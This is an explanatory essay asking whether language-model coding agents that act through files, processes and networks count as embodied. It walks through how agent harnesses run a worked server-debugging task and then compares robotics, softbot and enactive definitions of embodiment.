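# Embodiment without a physical body: AI agents acting through files, processes and networks

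## What does a computer offer a program that can act on it?

A language-model agent is software that operates a computer on someone's behalf. It joins a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests, such as opening a file, running a command or fetching a web page. The program returns the results to the model, which picks the next step, and this repeats until the job is done. Programmers mostly use these agents to write and repair software, but *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to one of the best known, says that agent can help with anything a person can do from a command line.

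AI agents of this kind have no limbs or sense organs, but they can reliably inspect a computer and change it. Some researchers call this a form of embodiment, and others disagree. Judging between these views requires knowing what an agent can sense and act on in a computer, and how a program that only produces text can do either.

### What is on the machine

Take a rented computer that runs Linux, a common operating system for servers, and hosts the website of a small shop.

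The kernel is the program at the core of the operating system. It loads early when the machine starts and controls the memory, disks and network hardware for as long as the machine is on. Other programs reach the hardware through the kernel, using a fixed set of requests known as system calls. When nginx, a popular web server, delivers the shop's front page to a customer, it makes a system call, and the kernel sends the data through the network card.

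A file is a named piece of stored data, with permissions that determine who may read, change or run it. On the shop's machine, anyone with a login can read nginx's configuration file, but only the administrator can edit it.

Permissions refer to user accounts. An account is an identity that the kernel attaches to whatever a person or program does, and many accounts don't belong to a person. On many Linux systems, the web server handles requests under an account called `www-data`, so that a flaw in the server does not give an intruder the administrator's powers.

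A process is a running program, with its own memory and an identifying number. For example, nginx is stored on disk as a file and becomes a process, say number 1047, when it starts. It is also a daemon, a process that runs in the background without user interaction, often starting when the machine does.

The shell is a program that takes typed commands and runs them. For example, `ls /var/log` prints the names of the files in the directory where Linux keeps its logs. Nearly every administrative job on a Linux machine can be done with a command, so a program that can use the shell can do most of what a human administrator does, within the permissions of its account.

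Finally, a program can use network connections, which link a process on one machine to a process on another. An incoming connection arrives at a numbered port, and usually only one process can listen on a given port at a time. Web servers listen on port 80 for unencrypted traffic.

Engineers designed all of this decades before language models existed, for people and for programs that people had written. The kernel checks which account a command runs under, but it cannot check who or what came up with the command.

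### The model and the harness

A language model works in tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of agents, describes a model on its own as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. Other software builds a reply by repeatedly drawing a token from that distribution, adding it to the sequence and running the function again. The function has no side effects and keeps no state of its own. Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens that one call can use. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's coding agent, notes that this limit covers input and output together.

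The harness is the ordinary program around the model. It builds the model's input, carries out the model's requests and returns the results. Without it, a model can only answer in text. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka thinks that the harness matters as much as the model in many applications. This would explain why the same model can seem far more capable inside a coding agent than in a plain chat window.

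Requests take the form of tool calls, structured text that the harness turns into operations. The Codex tool for shell commands, for example, has fields for the command, the directory to run it in and a time limit. Codex puts descriptions of its tools into the model's input from the start, so the model can choose among them. According to Anthropic, for tools from add-on servers, Claude Code by default includes only the tools' names and the servers' instructions in the input, and loads the full definitions on demand.

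The model usually runs far from the computer it acts on. Anthropic explains that Claude Code runs on the user's computer but sends prompts and model outputs over the network to use the model. Codex does much the same. The host is the computer on which the harness runs and its commands take effect. It may be a laptop in Lisbon, while the model generating the command to delete a file there runs in a data centre on another continent.

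When people use Claude Code through a web browser, the host is a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that Anthropic manages, and the user's code is copied there first. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a further split. Harnesses have often shared a container, a sealed-off area of a machine, with the files they work on, so the run ends if the container fails. Anthropic's newer service runs the harness and the code in separate places, which the company calls "decoupling the brain from the hands". The model, the harness and the machine the agent acts on can therefore be in three different places, and anyone who wants to say where the agent's body is has to choose among them.

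### One task, from request to answer

Suppose nginx on the shop's machine has stopped and will not restart. The owner opens an agent there and asks it to find out why.

The harness first builds the model's input. In Codex, according to Bolin, this includes general instructions, the tool descriptions, a statement of which files and network access the agent may use, and a short note with the current directory and the name of the user's shell. The owner's sentence comes last. The harness sends this input to the model's server, which returns a shell tool call with the command `journalctl -u nginx -n 20`. This command prints the last twenty log entries for the web server.

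So far the model has only produced a line of text, and nothing has happened on the shop's machine. The harness checks whether its settings allow the command or whether it must ask the owner first. Then it starts a shell, the shell starts `journalctl`, and the kernel opens the log files if the account has permission to read them. The harness collects the command's output, which includes a line with the words "Address already in use" next to the port number 80.

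The harness appends the tool call and its output, labeled with matching identifiers, to the earlier input and sends it all to the server again. Codex keeps each request independent of the last, so each one repeats the whole of the one before. The model uses this record to choose its next step.

That record now contains the error, which means another process is already listening on port 80. A sensible next tool call is `sudo ss -ltnp`, which uses administrator rights to show which process is listening on each port. The harness runs it, and the output shows that Apache, another web server, is listening on port 80.

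The model can now tell the owner that Apache has taken the port and ask which of the two servers should keep it. This reply would end the loop because it contains no tool call. Alternatively, the model can output another tool call to stop Apache. The earlier commands only read from the machine, but this one would take down whatever Apache was serving. Like them, it would be a short string of text that the harness converts into an operation.

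When a harness blocks a tool call, the model receives a rejection message in place of the result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not go on, according to Anthropic's *Agent loop*. *Agent loop* also gives an example of a programming job. The model calls a tool to run a test suite, gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, reruns the tests, and reports that all three pass. Anthropic counts this as four turns, one for each pass through the loop. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final reply, so the two companies' figures for turns are not comparable.

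Course notes from the University of Virginia summarize Claude Code's tool-use loop in a few lines of pseudocode. While the model's reply contains tool calls, the harness executes them, appends the results to the history and calls the model again. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the history grows with each one. When the history nearly fills the context window, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that this may remove detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

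### How text predictors came to manage machines

Li and colleagues trace the change to four additions, which arrived between 2022 and 2026 as separate product features.

The action loop came first. The research methods ReAct (2022) and Toolformer (2023) combined a model's reasoning with tool calls, and later systems removed the human from each pass through the loop. Li and colleagues compare the result to a scheduler, the part of an operating system that selects what runs next. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because a kernel's scheduler follows a fixed policy, while a model picks its next action based on whatever text is in its input.

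Next came a standard interface for tools. With function calling, a developer gives the model a list of named operations, and the model replies with a structured request for one of them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gave outside tools and data sources a common way to connect. In the operating-system comparison, the list of tools corresponds to the table of system calls, and an MCP server, which adds tools to the list, corresponds to a device driver.

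The third addition was state that outlives the model's reply, as agents began to write files and keep notes that later sessions load. The fourth was packaging, scheduling and control. Skills, which are installable packages of instructions and optional scripts, let people transfer a capability from one agent to another. Schedules and background tasks let work start or continue without a new request, and checkpoints let a user return to a saved session. By 2026, coding agents combined all four additions and ran with the developer's full privileges, but with few of the protections that operating systems have developed.

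In September 2026, Li and colleagues compared five widely used agents to show that the pattern is general. They used product documentation and source code to examine the command-line coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and two open platforms, OpenHands and AutoGPT.

| Capability | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | OpenHands | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action loop | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
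| Tool interface | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Plug-in tool servers (MCP) | yes | yes | yes | yes | partial |
| Reading and writing files | yes | yes | yes | yes | partial |
| Shell commands, new processes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partial |
| Sub-agents or parallel work | yes | yes | partial | yes | partial |
| Lasting memory | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Installable skills | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
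| Scheduled or automatic starts | yes | partial | partial | yes | yes |
| Resuming a saved session | yes | partial | yes | yes | partial |
| Network access | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Messages between agents | partial | partial | partial | yes | partial |
| Sandbox on the host | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Of the table's 65 cells, 52 are a plain yes, 13 are partial and none is a no. The scoring is generous. A capability counts even if it is off by default, and "partial" includes experimental features and ones that work only indirectly. AutoGPT accounts for six of the partial marks because it has become a platform for building workflows, and its file and shell operations run in a remote sandbox instead of on the user's own machine. Codex gets a partial mark for scheduling because scheduled tasks exist in ChatGPT but have no interface in the command-line program. Li and colleagues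 concede that individual cells are the weakest part of the table, and they left out agents that work mainly through a browser or a graphical desktop. Even so, files, commands, network access and lasting memory are now standard for developer agents.

They then argue more boldly that, for security analysis, such an agent *is* an operating system. It divides the host's resources among several activities, mediates between those activities and the outside through a fixed interface, and keeps state between sessions. A chatbot does none of these things. Other researchers treat the agent as an application and build a new operating system underneath it. The shop example somewhat supports the second view, because the real kernel still opened the log and controlled which process held port 80. Either side could accept the table, since their disagreement is about the agent's place in the stack.

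It also leaves open whether the agent is embodied. A hotel manager controls a building's heating, locks and telephones, but nobody calls the building the manager's body. Unlike the agent, though, the manager already has a body separate from the things they control.

*OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents that use computers and phones, describes an agent as having an environment, which is the system it operates in; an observation space, which is the information it can get about that system and its users; and an action space, which is the operations it can use to change things. Engineers often use bodily terms instead. Anthropic writes of a brain and hands, and the University of Virginia notes say the harness gives the model "hands and eyes" and tell students that they are building "an environment for an intelligent model to inhabit". These may be only figures of speech.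 An agent can read a log, stop a server, send a request to a distant machine and leave itself notes for later. Do these means of sensing and acting amount to a body?

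## What does it mean for software to be embodied?

Researchers argued over whether a program can have a body long before language models could run shell commands. The argument grew out of 1980s robotics, where embodiment was part of a proposal for building intelligent machines. By 2003, "embodiment" had at least six meanings, ranging from ones that fit almost any program to ones that exclude all software.

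### The case for robots

Early mobile robots worked in a fixed sequence. Shakey, which the research institute SRI built in the late 1960s, turned sensor readings into a model of the room. A planner then worked out a path inside the model before the robot moved. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks called this the sense-model-plan-act framework and argued that it had restricted how people built robots ever since.

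Shakey and its successors were very slow, even though their builders had arranged the surroundings to suit them and used the most powerful computers available. Most of the computing went into perception and building models. Stanford's CART lost track of its position because the shadows around it moved with the sun during its long runs.

Brooks concluded that a robot cannot obtain a complete internal model of the world, but can act competently without one by looking at the world again. In *Embodiment*, a chapter on how engineers might use the idea, Stepney quotes Brooks's advice to "use the world as its own model" and illustrates it with AI pioneer Herbert Simon's example of an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe, but most of that complexity comes from the beach.

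Brooks wanted robots to be both situated and embodied. A situated robot responds to its current surroundings rather than to an abstract description of them. An embodied robot has a body and experiences the world directly, so its actions immediately affect what it senses. Its intelligence comes partly from its sensors and its physical contact with the world, as well as from its computer. He thought that researchers had to build complete agents with real sensors and put them in changing surroundings to test an idea about intelligence properly.

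Brooks also attributed AI's neglect of the body to the limits of early computers. In 1948 Alan Turing considered a machine that could learn languages but judged that it would depend too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. Turing preferred games and codebreaking, which need little contact with the outside world. Brooks complained that later researchers had turned the limits of those early machines into principles.

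His boldest claim comes from a 1990 paper that Ziemke (2003) quotes in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, a survey of the word's meanings. He hypothesized that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world, so its builders must connect it to that world through sensors and actuators. Grounding ties symbols to things outside them, which gives the symbols consistent meaning. If he is right, a program that deals only with files cannot be intelligent.

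### Etzioni's softbot

In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) replied that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for studying complete agents in real environments. He argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too.

"Real" here means "not simulated". A virtual robot in a simulated room will never meet anything that the simulation's author left out. On a university's computer system, by contrast, people constantly log in and out, rename and delete files, and connect new machines, as Etzioni, Lesh and Segal point out in *Building Softbots for UNIX* (UNIX is the family of operating systems on which Linux is modelled). A program working there faces a world that is too large to know completely and that changes without warning, which is much of what Brooks wanted from a test.

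Their alternative to the robot was the softbot, or software robot, an agent that issues commands to a software environment and interprets the feedback. Its effectors are commands that change something, such as `mv`, which moves or renames a file. Its sensors are commands that return information, such as `ls`, which lists files. The first complete softbot was called Rodney, which is also Brooks's first name.

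A user gave Rodney a goal, and Rodney worked out the commands. It could watch a bulletin board and display any new post containing the word "bicycle", keep every file in a shared directory readable by the group, or, at midnight, compress all files over ten megabytes that nobody had changed for a week. Its planner chose among more than forty UNIX commands that the researchers had described in a formal language. Rodney alternated between planning and running commands to gather missing information. A separate part, the executor, sent the commands to the shell and interpreted the output. Etzioni and Weld's *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994) describes a later version that could also send mail, transfer files and use the search services of the time.

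Etzioni and colleagues expected the objection that a virus or a simple script would also count as a softbot. They listed eight capabilities a program might have, including planning, learning, running continuously and copying itself to another machine, and proposed that calling it a softbot is useful to the extent that it has them. They admitted that their own softbots had only a few.

Etzioni argued for doing research in software, where experiments are cheap and avoid problems such as noisy sensors, which he regarded as difficult but peripheral. He offered software as a complement to robots, and his case does not depend on whether a softbot has a body. Other writers have since read more into his argument, including Riegler (2002), who in *When is a cognitive system embodied?* lists him among those who think that embodiment need not be physical.

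Etzioni and Brooks disagreed most sharply over whether the mechanics of perception and movement are peripheral. Etzioni complained that work on mobile robots diverted effort from core AI research to these mechanics. For Brooks they were part of intelligence, so a test bed without them would leave out much of what it was supposed to test. Rodney's success at compressing files could not settle the disagreement, because someone had already described each command's effects in symbols that the planner could use.

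### From a test bed to a body

Franklin (1997) wrote in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI* that software with no physical body can be intelligent but must still be embodied, in the sense of being an autonomous agent structurally coupled with its environment. Etzioni's argument had not depended on this claim.

In Franklin's definition, an autonomous agent is situated in an environment and is part of it. Over time, the agent senses its environment and acts on it in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. The agenda comes from drives that evolution or a designer has built in. Franklin used "structural coupling", a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, for a fit between agent and environment. The agent must be able to sense the parts of the environment that matter to its needs and act to meet those needs.

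His example is Sumpy, a program that operated in a UNIX file system. It moved between directories, compressed some files, backed up others, and put itself to sleep when people were using the system heavily. The name comes from the subsumption architecture, a layered design that Brooks had developed for robots. Sumpy had a layer for each of its four activities, and each layer could sense and act. Brooks's design therefore also worked for software, at least for tidying files.

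Franklin also adapted Brooks's advice about models. He thought an agent should model its environment only where it must and otherwise sample it often. A program like Sumpy has little need for a map of the whole disk when `ls` lists the current contents of any directory.

In the same year, the computer scientist Kushmerick examined the word "body". Stepney reports that he was among those who noticed that roboticists rarely define embodiment beyond having a physical body that interacts with a physical environment. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use lessons from robots to build software agents, because the definition limits those lessons to physical systems.

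Stepney credits Kushmerick with the point that an embodied system can pass some of its computing to its environment, which makes some problems feasible and removes others altogether. This benefit does not obviously require a physical body. A program may also get it if its surroundings hold information that it would otherwise have to store or calculate.

This is still not a definition, and without one, people can only copy what robots visibly do. In *On Bots and Bacteria*, Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues credit Kushmerick with exposing the difficulty and set out to define embodiment.

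### A definition without physics

In their 1999 paper, they ask what is special about the relation between bodies and the world, and answer in terms of Maturana and Varela's concept of coupling. They call a system embodied in an environment if, whenever both exist, some of the environment's possible states can disturb the system's state and some of the system's possible states can disturb the environment's state.

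In symbols, let *S(X)* be the set of possible states of a system *X*, and *S(E)* the set of possible states of an environment *E*. Then *X* is embodied in *E* if:

> for every time *t* at which *X* and *E* both exist, there are non-empty sets *A* ⊆ *S(E)* and *B* ⊆ *S(X)* such that every state in *A* can perturb *X*, and every state in *B* can perturb *E*.

Embodiment here is a relation between a system and an environment, so calling something embodied requires naming the environment. The two need only be able to perturb each other's states, so a program that waits all night for a message is embodied the whole time, even if no message comes. The definition does not mention matter, life, intelligence or sensors. Quick and colleagues wanted it to be neutral partly because of artificial life, a field that tries to produce lifelike behaviour in software and other media. If such behaviour needs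 a physical body, much of that field's work cannot produce it.

They tried the idea out on a program called Phenomorph, which they modelled on the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacterium either "runs", swimming smoothly forward, or "tumbles", turning in a random direction. Chemical processes inside the cell promote tumbling, and contact with nutrients suppresses it. A bacterium heading towards food therefore keeps going for longer, so it moves up the nutrient gradient without a map or a sense of direction. It can do this across concentrations that differ by five orders of magnitude.

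Phenomorph did something similar on the web, with keywords chosen by the user in place of nutrients. Its core was a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off and change according to simple rules. A page stimulated the automaton in proportion to the keywords it contained. The more active the automaton was, the more likely the program was to run instead of tumble, both of which it did by following hyperlinks.

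Phenomorph responded to pages in a variety of ways that Quick and colleagues had not scripted, but it did not yet move reliably towards relevant information the way the bacterium moves towards food. The researchers had not aimed to build a good search tool. They planned to put the same program into an abstract mathematical space and a physical environment, which would have been a better test of whether the relation carries over from one kind of world to another, but they had not made that comparison when they published.

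Phenomorph is also an odd example for a definition that requires a system and its environment to affect each other. Web pages changed the program, but following a link didn't change the page, though it may have added a line to the server's log. Stepney distinguishes actions that only change where a system is, and therefore what it senses next, from actions that alter the environment, such as making or erasing a mark. She considers the second kind more fully embodied. By that standard, Sumpy was more embodied than Phenomorph because it compressed other people's files.

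### A thermostat, a stone and a printing daemon

A thermostat meets the 1999 definition. The room's temperature changes the thermostat's state, and the thermostat switches the heating, which changes the temperature. It also meets Franklin's stricter definition, since it senses, acts over time and has one built-in drive. Franklin and Graesser (1996) accepted this in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes".

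Quick and Dautenhahn's definition also counts a stone as embodied. The standard example is a granite outcrop in Antarctica. Wind erodes the outcrop, which in turn diverts the wind. Critics use this example against the definition, but Ziemke, in *Are Robots Embodied?*, traces it to another 1999 paper by Quick and Dautenhahn, so they knew how broad their definition was. Franklin's definition excludes the outcrop because a rock has no agenda.

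A printing daemon handles print jobs on a server. A new job changes the daemon's queue, and the daemon changes its environment by sending pages to a printer. That satisfies Quick and colleagues' definition, and the daemon probably satisfies Franklin's too. It runs continuously, and its actions affect what it senses later, because the printer reports when it has finished a page or run out of paper. Its only agenda is to empty the queue, which is no simpler than a thermostat's. Franklin and Graesser exclude a payroll program because it runs once and then waits to be called again, and its output does not normally affect its later input.

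Riegler objects that every system is structurally coupled with its environment in some sense. Even a word processor is, because keystrokes perturb it. If such coupling were enough for embodiment, ordinary office software would count as embodied, and embodiment could not explain why some things are intelligent, because everything would have it.

Quick and colleagues anticipated this objection. They wrote that being embodied only makes interaction possible and does not guarantee that any of it will be interesting. They thought that the degree of embodiment matters and that researchers could measure it. They suggested measuring the total complexity of the relation between system and environment, which might depend on the bandwidth of the channels between them and on the computing power in their interaction. Stepney adds other candidate measures from the group's papers, including how many of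 the system's states a disturbance can reach and how much the system's behaviour can vary. By her account, they hold that rich embodiment needs both high-bandwidth channels and a large scope for varied behaviour.

Requiring both helps with the daemon, because a busy print server may take in gigabytes a day but its behaviour hardly varies, so it would score low. The stone would presumably score lower still. But *On Bots and Bacteria* does not calculate the measure for anything, even Phenomorph, and the result would depend on what one counts as a state. A granite outcrop has vastly more possible states than a web crawler if each arrangement of its molecules counts as one.

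Riegler's discussion of a fly walking across a Rembrandt, an example from Maturana, suggests a remedy. The fly and the painting affect each other at the molecular level, but the effects die away and change nothing that matters to either. The definition could exclude such effects, but somebody would then have to decide what matters to a system. That would bring Franklin's drives, or something like them, back into a definition that had left them out.

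One also has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins. Stepney notes that it can be useful to treat a robot's body as part of the system for one analysis and as part of the environment for another. The same choice applies to an agent whose model, harness and host are in three different places. Moving the boundary changes which channels count, and therefore the degree of embodiment.

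### Which kinds of body could software have?

By the early 2000s, people often used "embodied" to mean quite different things. Ziemke sorted these uses into six notions, some of which were loose families of related views.

| Notion | What it requires | Something that has it | Could software have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | System and environment can each change the other's state | A granite outcrop | Yes |
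| Historical | The present coupling results from a history of interaction | Any living thing | Yes, if it developed in its environment |
| Physical | A physical body | A chair | No |
| Organismoid | A physical body that shares some of an organism's form or senses | A humanoid robot | No |
| Organismic | A living body | A bacterium | Not on its own |
| Social | Bodily states, such as posture, that play a part in social interaction | A person | Open |

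The historical notion is the most promising way to count software as embodied without also counting stones. Riegler considers a system embodied once it has become competent in the environment where it developed. He allows that computer programs could qualify if they result from self-organisation rather than explicit design. Rodney would not qualify, because its developers specified in advance what each command does, but a program that had learned the commands by using them might.

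Riegler's standard also depends on the domain. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof, but it stopped tapping when the people watching gave unconscious cues. It was well adapted to its audience but not embodied in the domain of arithmetic, and only the spectators saw any mathematics in the tapping.

According to Ziemke, the physical notion of embodiment includes chairs and tables but excludes software. Stepney argues that embodiment lies in the coupling with the environment, so running on physical hardware does not make a program embodied. A program copied to another computer is still the same program, and engineers work hard to make it behave the same way there.

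Stepney describes an experiment in which the researchers Thompson and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs through repeated variation and selection, to produce circuits on a reconfigurable chip that could tell two frequencies apart. Some of the circuits included components with no connection to the rest, yet stopped working when those components were removed. The circuits also didn't work on another chip or at a different temperature. They seem to have relied on electrical side effects, such as capacitance between neighbouring parts, that do not appear in the chip's logical design.

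This is a serious argument for physical bodies, because a system in the material world can draw on properties that nobody thought to include, and software environments mostly lack these. Stepney nonetheless thinks a program could have equally rich surroundings if its environment were open, like the web, growing and changing in ways that nobody can describe in advance. Both the program and the environment would also need sufficiently complex behaviour.

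Organismoid embodiment requires a physical body that resembles a living one in some respect. Ziemke's simplest example is a small wheeled robot with two microphones set as far apart as a cricket's ears. This spacing reduced the processing the robot needed to respond to the right sounds. Others apply the idea to human thought. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a neural network with no up or down and no front or back was very unlikely to generalise as people do. Another argument is that if people understand "grasping an idea" through grasping objects, a robot without a hand could hardly be expected to understand the phrase. Ziemke replies that hands may well be essential to human thinking, but that the notion of organismoid embodiment does not explain why.

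The organismic notion limits cognition to living bodies. Maturana and Varela called living things autopoietic, or self-producing, because their processes keep making the components that carry out those processes. A cell makes its own membrane, while a car plays no part in making its engine. Ziemke does not rule out artificial systems of this kind, but his example is a machine built from self-repairing materials. Software might run such a machine, but the machine, not the software, would have the living body. One drawback he sees in the notion is that equating life with cognition avoids the question of how human thinking differs from a bacterium's.

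Social embodiment concerns the role of posture, gesture and facial expression in social interaction. Ziemke leaves open whether it requires a living body or whether a computational system could have it. Animated characters on a screen, which their designers often call "embodied agents", make it easy to imagine that a computational system could.

Saunier, in *Bridging the gap between agent and environment*, distinguishes that visible figure from what he calls a conceptual body, a layer of software between an agent's decision-making part and the environment. The agent perceives and acts only through this layer. The decision-making part can influence the layer, but the environment controls it and limits what it can do. An agent may have either a visible figure or a conceptual body without the other.

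## Do language-model agents meet these definitions?

The coding agent on the shop's server is a good test case for these definitions. It has a shell and a user account, but no camera, face or wheels. It read nginx's log, found Apache on port 80, and could have stopped Apache with one more command.

| Definition | Is the agent embodied? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling (Quick and colleagues) | Yes | A log entry changes what the model does next, and a command changes the machine |
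| Autonomous agent (Franklin) | Mostly | Its actions affect what it senses later, but its agenda comes from the owner's request and ends with the reply |
| Historical (Riegler) | Arguably | The model learned what commands do instead of getting a list from its developers, but it learned this in training and not on this machine |
| Physical | No | The agent is software and would work the same way on another computer |
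| Organismoid | No | No part of it resembles an animal's form or senses |
| Organismic | No | It does not produce or repair the components it runs on |
| Social | No | It has no posture, gestures or facial expressions |

Language-model agents clearly meet only the structural coupling definition, which a granite outcrop also meets. Whether they meet Franklin's and Riegler's definitions depends on how the agent is set up and trained. If the owner schedules the agent to check a website every hour, its agenda outlasts a single request, which brings it closer to Franklin's definition. A model that learned by trial and error in real command-line shells comes closer to Riegler's definition than one that only learned from text about them.

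Researchers writing about language-model agents today rarely use these older definitions. They have made new ones, and the shop's agent has no body under most of them.

### Hardware and faces

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots run by general-purpose models, defines an embodied agent as a model, a harness and a body. The body is the hardware, physical or simulated, through which the agent perceives and acts, including its sensors, motors and hand-held tools. A robot arm in a simulated kitchen counts as a body, but a command shell does not, so a coding agent has a model and a harness but no body.

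In this account, a body supplies observations, turns commands into motion and contact, and limits what the agent can perceive and do. A shell does all of this except produce motion and contact. But a simulated arm produces no real motion either. When it drops a simulated cup, only numbers in a computer's memory change, whereas stopping Apache from a shell can take down a real website. The simulated arm differs from the shell in having a shape and a position in space. That is a sensible requirement for a survey about moving from simulations to robots, but a weak reason to deny that any other software has a body.

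Dong and colleagues also report that in 2026 two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5, controlled robots directly without changes to their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. By Dong and colleagues' definition, the same model can be part of an embodied agent in one job and a disembodied agent in the next, depending on what its harness connects it to.

*6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* (2026) is stricter and counts only agents with physical carriers, such as industrial robot arms or unmanned vehicles. *Physical AI* (2026) explains why this distinction matters to engineers. Digital and physical agents can both plan, remember and use tools, but a digital agent mainly changes information, for example by editing files. A physical agent has to cope with limited sensing and uncertain movements, and must check what happened, not only whether a command was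 sent. The shop's agent has a milder version of this last problem, because a command to restart nginx can finish without an error while the website stays down. A careful agent therefore requests the front page afterwards.

*Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, counts on-screen avatars, AI glasses and robots as embodied, but not agents that exist only on the web without a visual form. By this definition, the shop's owner could give the agent a body by adding a cartoon face that reads out its replies. The face may change how people treat the agent, and one of the paper's reasons for wanting embodiment is that it makes users trust an agent more. But the agent would still read the same logs and run the same commands, so the face does not help to explain what it can do to a server.

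*Making High-Level AI Design Decisions Explicit Using a Binary Stream System-Designation Approach* (2024), a catalogue of choices that AI designers face, gives the loosest recent definition. It counts a system as embodied if it has continuous access to information about its own hardware and software, such as battery charge or processor load, even if it cannot act. The shop's agent can get these figures by running a command but does not receive them continuously, so it does not meet the definition. A programmer could change that with a few lines of code that add the processor load to every input.

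### When does stored history count as a body?

In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) define a body by what it does. A body is a particular, continuing organisation with its own state, which must change what the agent can perceive and do. The consequences of the agent's actions must also affect that same organisation and alter its later possibilities. A simulated body can meet these conditions, but an avatar that only voices the agent's output cannot.

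Chen and Chen apply the test to Hermes Agent, an assistant that keeps personal notes and a profile of its user and loads them into later sessions. The notes change Hermes's replies, but Chen and Chen conclude that Hermes has no body, because this stored history does not constrain what Hermes can perceive or do and does not receive the consequences of Hermes's actions. They conclude the same about persistent personal agents as a class.

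The agents in DECIDE-SIM do meet these definitions. In this simulation, each of four language-model agents has a supply of power that falls every turn, and an agent whose power reaches zero shuts down permanently. An agent's body is little more than a location and a power level, but the power level determines whether the agent can continue to act, and agents can change their levels by transferring power to each other.

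A coding agent with a shell might meet this standard, though Hermes does not, because the coding agent's own actions can change what it can do next. If the shop's agent fills the disk with debugging output, it cannot save another file until someone clears some space. If it deletes a program it relies on, it can no longer use that program.

For this to count, the machine would have to persist, because an agent that gets a fresh container for every job doesn't carry the consequences of one job into the next. The machine would also have to be part of the agent rather than its surroundings, which is hard to argue when the shop's website and the shop's owner use the same disk as the agent.

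### Does the agent have anything to lose?

Chen and Chen took their criteria from the enactive approach in cognitive science, which begins with living things. An organism is always at risk of falling apart, and things in the world matter to it because they help or hinder its efforts to survive. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, used this approach to argue that language models do not use language as people do. They say models lack embodiment, participation (the effort of making sense together) and precariousness (the constant risk of breakdown that an organism's activity holds off).

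Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak", words people invent to get past automatic moderation on social media, such as "unalive" for "dead". People coin these words because they care about the subject and a filter would block the usual terms. Birhane and McGann grant that a model might swap words if prompted, but think it unlikely to do so spontaneously to keep a conversation going, because it has nothing at stake.

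They were writing about chatbots, and their evidence includes a ChatGPT conversation from April 2023. One of their arguments is much weaker against an agent with a shell. They compare a chatbot to a video game that generates new landscape wherever the player walks. The chatbot can always produce more text, they argue, but that text has no reliable relationship to the real world and no way to form one. In the shop example, though, the log entry about port 80 came from the machine, not the agent. If the model guesses wrongly about which program holds the port, the next command's output will show the mistake.

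The argument from precariousness is stronger. If the agent crashes its own harness, the run ends, and the model had no processes of its own to prevent this. Linux can restart a daemon that has died, but then Linux is doing the maintenance. An engineer could give the agent a power supply like the ones in DECIDE-SIM, and Chen and Chen would accept this as precariousness if the agent's survival depended on it. Birhane and McGann probably would not, because they mean a network of processes that keeps producing itself, and the power supply is only a number that falls.

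Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, start from similar theories but reach a more mixed conclusion. They deny that a language model is an autonomous agent, because its own activity neither produces nor directly affects it, and because it does not generate its own goals. They also reject the view that such models are mere statistics, and call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". They say it has other kinds of embodiment in place of a living body: the text it learned from, the digital interfaces that extend it, and the hardware and energy it uses. An agent with shell access has far more embodiment through interfaces than a chatbot does.

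De Santis and Rizzi (2025), in *Noosemia*, also draw on the enactive tradition, but come closest to saying yes. They describe language-model agents as embodied "only within the narrow confines of digital systems", and argue that the cycle of perception, action and adaptation is intact there. An agent breaks a goal into parts, acts through a browser or a command line, and adjusts its plan to the feedback. They call this "digital enaction", though they admit it is extremely simple so far. They consider the remaining limits technical, and think the same design could work in a physical body with suitable sensors and motors.

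The shop's agent went through the cycle De Santis and Rizzi describe to find Apache, but a thermostat goes through one too. Their larger claim is that an agent constructs its own world of relevance through this cycle, and they support it with an analogy to living things and little evidence. Birhane and McGann could reply that port 80 is relevant to the shop's owner, who wants the website back, and not to the agent. The disagreement is over whether a cycle of sensing and acting is enough for embodiment, or whether the agent must also have something to lose.

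### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan's *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) accepts that an agent on a server has no body but argues that it can be intelligent without one, as long as it is grounded. In the shop, "port 80" is grounded because it refers to something on the machine that responds consistently whenever the agent tests it.

They define intelligence as the possession of four properties, which they draw from five published definitions, and ask whether each requires a body.

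The first is motivation. To pursue a goal, an agent must rank some states of its environment above others. Symbols alone don't provide this ranking, so it must come from the things they refer to. Several theories tie motivation to an organism's need to survive. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a difficult, long-running goal, and that a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could take its place.

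The second is prediction, which they think requires neither a body nor grounding, since language models learned to predict text from text alone. The third is understanding causes, which requires interaction. The agent must act, observe what changes and connect the change to its action, but the environment only has to follow consistent rules.

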